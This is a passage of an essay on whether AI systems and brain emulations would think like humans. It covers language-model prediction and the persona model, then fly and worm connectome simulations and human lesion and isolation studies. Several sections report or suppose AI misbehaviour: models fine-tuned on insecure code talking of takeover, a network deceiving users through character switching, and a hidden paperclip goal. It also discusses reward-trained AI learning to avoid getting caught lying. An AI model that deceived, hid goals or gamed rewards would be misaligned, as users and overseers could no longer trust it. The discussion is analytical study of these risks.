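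Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and only two words ever follow. Three-quarters of writers correctly put "Canberra" and a quarter put "Sydney". (These proportions are invented.) The entropy is then about 0.81 bits, and three models would score as follows:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Nearly always correct | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.67 |
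| Matches the writers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 |

To predict people well, a model has to predict their errors too. The model that is nearly always correct does worst, because it receives a heavy penalty whenever a writer makes the mistake.

A model can also predict text better by working out who is writing. Suppose half of the writers are Australians, who always name Canberra as their capital, and the rest guess, writing "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half. Together they still write "Canberra" three times for every "Sydney". A model that can tell the groups apart from earlier sentences has a loss of 0 bits on the Australians and 1 bit on the guessers, or 0.5 bits on average. The best model that can't tell them apart has an average loss 0.31 bits higher. Training on prediction therefore favours networks that pick up clues about what a writer knows and believes, which is at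 least the beginning of social understanding.

### Same output, different steps

Yampolskiy proposed that one mind understands how another functions if it can accurately predict the other's output. By that standard, a good enough language model would understand people. Two minds able to predict each other perfectly would not have to be identical, although Yampolskiy claimed they would. Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulating a system and emulating it allows for two systems that always produce the same outputs through different steps.

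In the Canberra example, a program could reach 0.75 and 0.25 by looking up how often each word has followed the sentence. Another could store the right answer together with an estimate of how many people get it wrong. A third could confuse the two cities as the writers do, with "Sydney" sometimes coming up first because it is more famous. All three have a loss of 0.81 bits, so we can't tell from the loss which one training has produced, and we can tell even less about its motives.

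A network can't rely on a lookup table for language as a whole, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. It has to learn procedures that work on text it has never seen. To predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, it needs some way of multiplying. That could be the method children learn at school, but any method that gives the same digits will do.

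Low loss is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in rare situations, because loss is an average. If some kind of text makes up one part in a million of the training data, a divergence of 10 bits on it adds only 0.00001 bits to the average. So a model could match people closely in ordinary conversation and still behave quite differently from them in circumstances that hardly anyone has written about.

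### Models as characters

Some researchers think that prediction produces, for practical purposes, a human-like character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this view at length in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues, who wrote about role play in language models in 2023.

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. By predicting a vast number of such texts, it learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AIs. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and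 colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as it does to David, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

The theory has a consequence that researchers can test. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose that the network starts with a 98 per cent probability that the Assistant is honest and 2 per cent that it is malicious, and that an honest assistant would slip a security flaw into a program 1 per cent of the time and a malicious one 80 per cent. After a single example of a flawed program, Bayes' rule gives:

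P(malicious) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.62

If the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps for teaching a class, both kinds of assistant would be about equally likely to write one, and the probability would stay close to 2 per cent. The numbers are made up, but experiments have found a similar pattern. Models that researchers trained to write insecure programs that users hadn't requested began to talk about harming humans or taking over the world. Models did not change in this broader way when the requests in their training explicitly asked for insecure programs.

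Nobody would predict that result from the network's structure, but we might predict it of a person, since someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways. This is good evidence that human intuition can help predict how a trained AI will behave. However, Marks and colleagues don't think all later training works like Bayesian updating, because some features inside the trained models have no counterpart in the models before that training.

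A language model can learn from human writing to play characters with inhuman motives. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training favoured paperclips. The likely source is the many stories and essays that warn of a dangerous AI that wants to make them.

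Language models also make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the author rather than the character. If a novelist wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C, her characters may say so too. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour is taken as support for it while much strange behaviour is attributed to the author's mistakes. They do accept that text written for a purpose other than portraying the character would be evidence against the theory, as when a novelist uses the digits in a character's speech to send coded messages.

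### Predictors and the people they predict

Yudkowsky (2023) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training method. He argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a person is harder than being one. GPTs are a series of language models from OpenAI. The internet probably contains lists in which the product of two prime numbers comes before the primes. Whoever wrote such a list only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors to predict what comes next. The model also has to guess experimental results that the scientists already knew when they wrote their papers.

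These examples refute the idea that a model trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky also inferred that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since their task is different from a human's and harder. A commenter on the post objected that the difference supports this conclusion but the difficulty does not. The hardest parts of a task may also have little effect on what anyone learns from it. If an exam includes one question that no student can answer, students still prepare for the others, which determine their marks.

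Yudkowsky's point about errors is stronger. He wrote that a GPT learns to predict human mistakes, which is not the same as being prone to them. Suppose a teacher knows that one pupil always forgets to carry. To predict his answer to 27 + 15, she adds the columns without carrying and gets 32, though she knows that the correct answer is 42. She follows the pupil's steps because that's the easiest way to predict his answer, but this doesn't make her bad at arithmetic. A language model might likewise contain many pieces of human-like reasoning and use them for a purpose that no human has.

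In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare a large language model (LLM) to an actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each of them will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she would start to confuse one drunk with another and predict them less well, so any process that kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would keep her sober. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training a model to sound angry or noble does not make it angry or noble inside.

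The comparison to an actress works best for states that would interfere with her job. Being drunk would make her worse at telling Alice from Carol, but being human wouldn't, and ordinary human ways of thinking might even help. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans have a shortcut. To guess what an angry friend will do, we can let part of ourselves become angry and notice what we feel like doing, because her brain is built like ours. A language model starts out nothing like a human and has to learn to predict us from scratch. They expect the most effective method to be something other than becoming like us. This is plausible, but it is a guess about which methods are easiest to learn in training, and we can't confirm it from the loss formula.

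Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects more generally to inferring how an AI thinks from its training task. At the level of description where an AI is a predictor of the next token, a human is a predictor of the next sensory input. Few of us would describe a friend's sense of humour as prediction, even if it comes from a brain that learned by predicting. Similarly, learning by prediction doesn't show whether a language model's thinking is alien or human.

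### The character or the network

The persona and predictor views are partly compatible. The Assistant could be a human-like character even if the network that produces it is as unlike a human as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Predicting what the AI will do would then depend partly on whether the network ever acts for itself.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinion on whether the network has goals apart from those of the character it plays. At one extreme, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. At the other, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. An intermediate possibility is that later training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which could push towards a result that none of the characters wants.

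They illustrate this last possibility with two imaginary characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know who won, so a researcher looking for a lying character would not find one, but the user would still be deceived.

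An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a little evidence on this question. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will work out a dice probability, one of its favourite tasks, and if it lands tails, Claude must write a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the network continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, the network gave clearly higher odds to whichever side led to the preferred task. Before its later training, the same network usually gave each side about an even chance.

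There is no reason to expect a pure predictor of human text to bias the coin, so later training must have added something. That training may have given the network preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into text that was supposed to come from someone else. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't settle how much an assistant's character explains its behaviour.

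### Training by reward

The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's point about difficulty added, in the same comment on his post, that by 2024 the question of what a model would become if it learned only from human text was already academic. Developers were also training models on feedback and on text written by other models. The reward used in training on feedback need not depend on whether a person would have written the answer, so it can pull a model away from human writing.

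Developers often limit how far this can go by subtracting a penalty for departing from the earlier model. If r is the reward for an answer and β is the weight of the penalty, training would ideally multiply each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose "Canberra" gets a reward of 1 and "Sydney" gets 0. The probability of "Canberra" then rises from 75 to 89 per cent with β = 1, and to 99.8 per cent with β = 0.2. In the second case the model almost never makes the human mistake, but it still chooses between answers that people give.

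Now suppose that every ordinary answer to a problem fails, and the only answer that earns the reward of 1 is a very odd one that the earlier model would have given once in a billion tries. With a strong penalty (β = 0.2), the probability of that answer is still only about one in seven million, so the model stays close to human writing. With a weak penalty (β = 0.04), the probability rises to almost 99 per cent, even though hardly anyone would write such an answer. In practice, this can happen only if the odd answer turns up during training, which it may never do.

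Programs can become highly skilled by learning from reward alone, without human examples. In 2017, researchers trained networks to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without showing them any human games. Marks and colleagues accept that whatever pursues the goal in such a program can't be a human-like character, because the program was never exposed to one. They give two reasons why a language model might be different. Later training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and the easiest way to get reward may be to adapt a character it has already learned, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for arms and wings. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn secret codes that were rare in their original training text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

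Byrnes expects reward to eventually shape AIs more than imitation does. He thinks an AI could achieve something difficult in only two practical ways. It could imitate people who can do it, or it could want some outcome and search for actions that bring it about. He thinks today's language models get almost all of their ability from imitation, and aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. An AI that searches for whatever works lacks that restraint. If it is rewarded for making people happy, it may find that drugging them works best, and if it loses reward for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

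In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the competence of human brains comes entirely from learning by reward, whereas a language model's comes largely from imitation. A language model can use its prediction of the next word directly as its own next word. A person who predicts what someone else will say predicts sounds, but to say it herself she has to send commands to her larynx, so she can't turn the prediction into speech as directly. If Byrnes is right, an AI that learned more as the brain does could have less human motives than a language model has. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent.

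In a discussion below his 2026 essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing and science without outside help. Byrnes argues that for the models to do the same, they would have to decide which new ideas to keep by judging their results, or errors would build up. He also argues that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

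One reader answered that humans also judge ideas by results, and most people don't become ruthless. A model that began by imitating people might keep something like their social instincts while it learned from results. The reader also pointed out that reward already made up a growing share of training, which should make Byrnes less sure that a model's ability comes mainly from imitation. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between. They disagree partly about whether a model can pick up that learning process from human examples at all.

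Marks and colleagues report that developers greatly increased later training during 2025, and that in their experience the Assistant's character still predicted the model's behaviour at least as well as before. They think this could change if developers train AIs for work with no human precedent, such as interpreting genetic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. Even then, a model might continue to base its behaviour on earlier AI assistants, since each new model's training text contains more writing about them.

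## Brain simulations and altered human brains

Nobody can yet test the first half of the claim directly, by copying a human brain and talking to the copy. The closest evidence comes from simulations of much smaller brains and from people who lost something that an emulation might also lack, such as a working body, normal brain chemistry or contact with other people.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published the first map of its wiring nearly 40 years ago (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). Researchers now have about ten such maps, but nobody has fully simulated the animal, which suggests that wiring alone is not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with a simulated body and surroundings reproduce some basic behaviours. They also scored published models of several species from 0 to 3 on ten features, and no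 model scored highly on all ten.

An experiment with living worms suggests why. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording activity across the rest of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found that one neuron clearly affected the other in 6 per cent of the measured pairs. They then ran the same experiment in a model built from the wiring diagram.

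Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did respond more strongly on average, but agreement across all pairs was poor. The model's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were less accurate than assuming the average response every time. Randi and colleagues then let the computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram, and the agreement improved but stayed poor.

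Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. In 18 mutant worms that largely lack this signalling, the wiring predicted the measurements somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of these "wireless" signals, which a diagram of synapses leaves out. The worms in the experiment were held still and less active than normal ones, so their neurons may behave differently when they crawl.

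Models of part of the worm's nervous system have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Without any input, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that other researchers had found in the worm's own network.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

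The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple model of its brain has worked surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons. For each one, let v be the voltage across its membrane and g the input currently acting on it. Between signals, both change according to:

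dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T
dg/dt = −g / τ

V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. The voltage v moves towards a level set by the input g, while g fades. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. After 1.8 milliseconds, g changes in every neuron it connects to, by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. g rises if the firing neuron excites other cells and falls if it inhibits them.

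Solving these equations for a neuron at rest shows that a signal through one synapse raises its voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to signal at the same moment, or fewer if they signaled repeatedly.

Shiu and colleagues took the connections between neurons, and the number of synapses in each connection, from electron microscope images of a real fly. Software predicted from the same images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The remaining values came from earlier work and are the same for every neuron, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which was the model's one free parameter. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it. The model leaves out hunger, hormones, learning, the shapes of neurons, and the gap junctions through which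 some neurons pass current directly.

A hungry fly extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, when it tastes sugar. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring.

They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis moved:

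| | Flies extended it | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95 per cent), but always guessing "no extension" would have got 92 right (87 per cent). Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without these 106. The lower figure is a better guide because most of the 106 were easy to get right.

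Press reports often give a different number. Futurism wrote that the model predicted the fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, traced that figure to company announcements and noted that the 2024 paper does not give it. The figure may come from the 106 types in the table. None of these percentages measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces, because the tests covered only feeding and antenna grooming.

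The best evidence for the model is that it correctly predicted something researchers did not expect. They had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated the neurons in living flies and found the same pattern, which nobody had adjusted the model to produce.

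The model failed on a neuron type called Phantom, which makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that normally suppresses this response. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to work partly through the drifting chemicals that complicate predictions in the worm.

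### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims and describes the fly as a combination of published parts, with Shiu and colleagues' model as the brain.

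The program exchanges signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number more than 1,000 in a real fly. Their firing sets the walking speed, turning and grooming for a separate controller that moves the legs. Engineers trained this controller to imitate walking flies and chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects it. The fly's visual system also runs, but Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The brain model therefore helps select between a few actions but doesn't generate the walking movements.

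Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a realistic walk proves little about the simulated brain behind it. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team made a virtual fly body walk by connecting it to a simulated worm brain and training a network to translate between the two. A worm has no legs, and according to Troitsky Variant a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total, so the walk must have come from the training.

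The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, while the company describes controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the fly's gait came from training. Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, conceded that the fly is "not a full blown copy". By mid-October 2026, the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on it.

The wiring data improved in September 2026, when the journal *Cell* published a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle at this scale. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a way to fit all 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip.

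Within days, people were posting videos of fly brains that played computer games, traded cryptocurrency and steered robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed the code for the demonstrations that had made it public. The maker of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, said the fly had learned a single track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Other builders trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, or ran the training through the wiring itself. Mineault concluded that the connectome was "beside the point" in these projects. Most lacked a working loop from the senses through the brain to movement.

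A preprint from the following month comes closer. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the wiring of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and the same simple neuron equation. They trained nothing. Two fixed rules link the network to a virtual body: smells and approaching objects set the activity of sensory neurons, and the activity of leg motor neurons sets the fly's walk. They placed 32 sources of odour behind walls in nine arenas and counted how many the fly reached:

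| Condition | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron's connections sent to random partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Earlier leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

Eon's critics had asked for this comparison. In Minnick and colleagues' fly, both the particular wiring and continuous sensory information mattered.

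They also tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, and seven passed fully. Some of the others worked only after the team added something missing from the wiring diagram. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's neuron until they added an electrical connection by hand.

Even some of the seven were wrong in one respect. When a living fly's steering neuron fires on one side, the fly turns towards that side. In the simulation, the same neuron increased activity in the legs on that side, as the test required, but this made the virtual body turn the other way. So the virtual fly could behave like a real one, finding its food almost every time, even though part of its steering worked backwards.

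### Same wiring, different activity

Two brains with identical wiring can behave differently. Suppose that two neurons excite each other, and that each pass around the loop multiplies their activity by k. With the same wiring, their activity after 20 passes falls to 12 per cent of its starting level if k is 0.9, but grows nearly sevenfold if k is 1.1.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. They treated one artificial network as the real brain and trained a second to reproduce its activity. The two had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, because a scientist with a connectome knows the connections but must guess the rest. The wiring often did not determine the activity, even when the network performed a specific task. Recordings from a few neurons could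 remove the ambiguity, and the paper's theory helps to choose which ones to record.

The fly's sense of smell is a real example. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells. When Minnick and colleagues used the wiring without adjustment, an odour activated 68 per cent of them, and they stayed active after the odour had gone. Different odours produced almost the same pattern of activity. The team then reduced one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength. After this change, an odour typically activated about 7 per cent of the cells, and they quietened when the input stopped.

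This one adjustment also changed what the fly could learn. The team simulated training by weakening the synapses that were active when the fly smelled a particular odour. Before the adjustment, this reduced the network's response to an unrelated odour by just as much, so a fly with this brain could not learn to avoid one specific smell. After the adjustment, the response to the unrelated odour fell by only 13 to 28 per cent as much as the response to the trained one. If an emulation of a person had errors of this kind, it might have all the person's memories and still be unable to tell one friend from another, or to learn that one of them had lied.

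Scientists can sometimes find the missing values by training a network to do what the animal does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the measured wiring of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The network then predicted neural activity not used in training, and according to Troitsky Variant, its predictions matched about 25 independent studies. This works well for motion detection, which researchers can define exactly and which depends on a repetitive, well-mapped part of the brain. Defining a task that determines the values behind someone's sense of humour would be harder. Training can also produce the right behaviour from the wrong brain, as the digital sphinx shows.

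### Mice and people

Flies may be unusually easy to simulate. Mineault points out that their brains vary little from one fly to the next and that wiring determines much of what they do, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. Kyllmann and Keesey add that a connectome shows one brain at one moment, and that the number of synapses in a connection does not directly give the connection's strength. Both problems should be worse in a brain whose connections record a lifetime of experience.

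Mapping of mammal brains is still at an early stage. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. People have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

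A complete map of a human brain would fill two to three billion one-terabyte drives. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, though the price may well keep falling.

Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping it. A technician can take years to image a preserved brain, but activity has to be recorded in a living one. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. In people, doctors can record single neurons only in tiny areas and only for medical reasons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's remedy needs recordings from only some neurons, but nobody knows how many a human brain would require.

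Existing human-scale brain simulations test whether computers can handle that many neurons. They don't copy any person's connections, and they can't hold a conversation or work out what someone else believes. No simulation of any kind yet tests human social understanding, so the closest evidence comes from people whose brains or circumstances have changed. Their cases can show which losses a human mind tolerates, but they can't show that software would work as well, because these people still have living neurons with all or nearly all of their chemistry intact.

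### Brains that have been switched off

Copying a brain interrupts its activity, so it matters whether a person survives such an interruption. Surgeons who repair the aorta, the body's main artery, sometimes cool the patient and stop their circulation. The cold protects the brain and suppresses its electrical activity. In 2001 Mark Stecker and colleagues reported on 109 patients monitored during such operations and found that electrical activity at the scalp disappeared at an average temperature of about 18°C.

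Patients can wake from this with their memories and personality, though long interruptions carry a risk. In a 1999 study, David Reich and colleagues tested 149 heart and aorta patients before and after surgery. Patients whose circulation had stopped for 25 minutes or more were more likely to do badly afterwards on tests of memory and fine movement.

Long-term memories must therefore be stored in the brain's lasting structure and chemistry, since they survive when its ordinary electrical activity stops. This helps the case for emulation, because a copy's makers would not need to capture the exact pattern of firing at the moment of death. They could start the model from a quiet state and expect it to lose only what the person was thinking about at the time. But scalp electrodes can miss weak or deep activity. The operation also leaves every molecule roughly where it was, while a scan would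 keep only the details its designers chose to measure.

### A mind that can barely move its body

Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, leaves people awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. Many can move only their eyes. In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues adapted standard tests of memory, attention, reasoning and language so that patients could answer by eye movement, and compared 10 patients with 40 healthy people. Patients with damage only in the brainstem could recover broadly intact thinking. The researchers linked the remaining problems to damage elsewhere in the brain.

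Their wishes and feelings also remain recognisable. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French association for people with the syndrome in 2011. Of the 65 patients whose answers they analysed, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Unhappy patients may have been less willing to reply, so the true proportion of happy patients could be lower.

The body may matter more for understanding other people than for reasoning. According to one theory, we recognise an expression partly by copying it slightly with our own face. In 2010 Francesca Pistoia and colleagues found that locked-in patients had difficulty recognising negative expressions. But in the same year Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto found that 37 people with Moebius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces, recognised expressions as well as 37 people without it. Brain damage may explain the locked-in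 patients' difficulty, or people paralysed from birth may learn to read faces in another way.

An emulation with a crude body could therefore probably still think, and might still want to see its family, but at first it could be worse at reading their faces. The comparison with locked-in patients doesn't extend to an emulation with no body at all. These patients can't act, but they still see and hear, and their hearts and hormones still influence their brains. A bodiless emulation might receive none of these signals.

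### Normal intelligence, altered judgement

Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can change how people treat others while leaving most of their intellect intact. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, an accountant who had part of his frontal lobes removed along with a tumour. His IQ was still above 130, but he could not keep a job, went bankrupt after an unwise business partnership and divorced twice. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested his social knowledge, including how well he could predict the consequences of people's actions. He did as well as healthy people or better, even though he did not act on that knowledge in his own life.

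Similar damage can alter moral judgement. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with damage on both sides of this region, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. All three groups answered most kinds of scenario alike. But on the hardest ones, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find and kill a whole group of people, the six patients were much more likely to approve of the harmful act that saved more lives. In a 2010 experiment, Liane Young and colleagues found that patients with this kind of damage also judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently than others did. In their answers, the patients gave less weight to what the person had intended.

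Drugs are a closer comparison to a faulty emulation than lesions are, because a lesion destroys a whole region, while a faulty emulation might have every region but the wrong chemistry. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. Compared with a placebo, it made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game about dividing money. Most brain models still leave out chemicals like serotonin.

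These results suggest that an emulation might not be human-like even if it passes ordinary tests of ability. EVR would have passed an exam in contract law, and probably an interview about office manners. If he had been an emulation, his makers would have discovered the fault only by watching him work with colleagues for months. But all of these patients still spoke normally and kept most human knowledge and tastes, and psychologists could describe precisely how their judgement had changed. If small errors in an emulation have effects like these, human psychology will still be a useful guide to it, though a less reliable one.

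### No company

Even a perfect copy of a human brain could develop mental problems if it had nothing to perceive and nobody to talk to. In 1954 William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published an experiment at McGill University in which they paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed and do nothing. The students wore translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, which blurred their sight and touch. Few lasted more than two or three days. They became irritable, had trouble concentrating, did worse on some tests and saw things that weren't there. The researchers could not separate the effects of reduced sensation from those of boredom, confinement and expectation.

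Prison research concerns loneliness more directly. In a study published in 2000, Henrik Steen Andersen and colleagues followed Danish prisoners awaiting trial, 133 in solitary confinement and 95 in ordinary conditions. During their time in prison, 28 per cent of those in solitary developed a psychiatric disorder, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Because the authorities chose who went into solitary, existing differences between the prisoners may explain some of this gap. In a study of shorter isolation, published in 2020, Livia Tomova and colleagues reported that 40 volunteers craved company after ten hours alone, and that a region deep in the brain responded to pictures of people socialising much as it responded to food when they had fasted.

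An emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than a human would experience ten hours in 36 seconds, and three days in a little over four minutes. An engineer who left one running during a coffee break could isolate it for longer than most of the McGill students accepted. Isolation distresses people too, so the emulation's distress would be evidence that it was human-like. But the emulation would soon become a poor guide to how the original person thinks and behaves. Engineers could avoid this by pausing it whenever it had no company.

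### Learning about other minds late

A human brain also needs the right experience to develop social understanding. Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They then ask where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Most hearing five-year-olds correctly answer that she will look in the basket, where she wrongly believes it is. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a test of this kind to 26 deaf children aged between eight and 13 who used sign language, and only 35 per cent passed.

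The cause was limited early conversation, not deafness itself. Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight and reported in 2007 that those whose deaf parents had signed with them from birth did as well as hearing children. Children with hearing parents were delayed whether they signed or spoke, and most had far less conversation in their early years. Some of the tests needed hardly any language, so the children's difficulty was not just in understanding the questions.

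The delay can last into adulthood. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared two groups of deaf people in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had emerged at a school in the 1970s and 1980s. The older group had learned an early form of the language with few signs for thinking and knowing, and understood false beliefs less well than the younger group. About two years later, the older group had learned more of these signs and understood false beliefs better.

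An emulation of an adult would have that adult's understanding of other people, as long as the copy preserved what she had learned. An emulation of a newborn, or of an adult whose learned connections the scan missed, would have a human brain's architecture but might need years of conversation before it understood other people normally. The Nicaraguan adults also show that language can teach people something about minds that years of watching others had not. But they already had human brains, so their progress doesn't show how much a system without one could learn from language alone.

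## Tests of social understanding in AI systems

Researchers can use language models to find out how much a system without a human brain can learn about other minds from language. Since 2023, they have given these models theory-of-mind tests that psychologists wrote for children and adults. They have also had the models play games, answer questions about feelings, pose as humans and try to persuade people.

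### What the false-belief task shows in a child

The story of Sally's marble is one form of the false-belief task. In another, a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets inside. The experimenter closes the box and asks what a friend who has never looked inside will think it contains. Three-year-olds usually say sweets. Most five-year-olds correctly say crayons.

To get this right, a child has to keep what she knows about the box separate from what her friend believes, and answer from the friend's belief even though she knows it is false. Psychologists take a pass as evidence that she understands that people can hold false beliefs and will act on them. They can infer this much from a short answer because they already know a lot about children. A five-year-old has heard few stories of this kind, and her brain works much like the psychologists' own, so she is unlikely to have reached the answer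 some other way.

### Kosinski's results and Ullman's alterations

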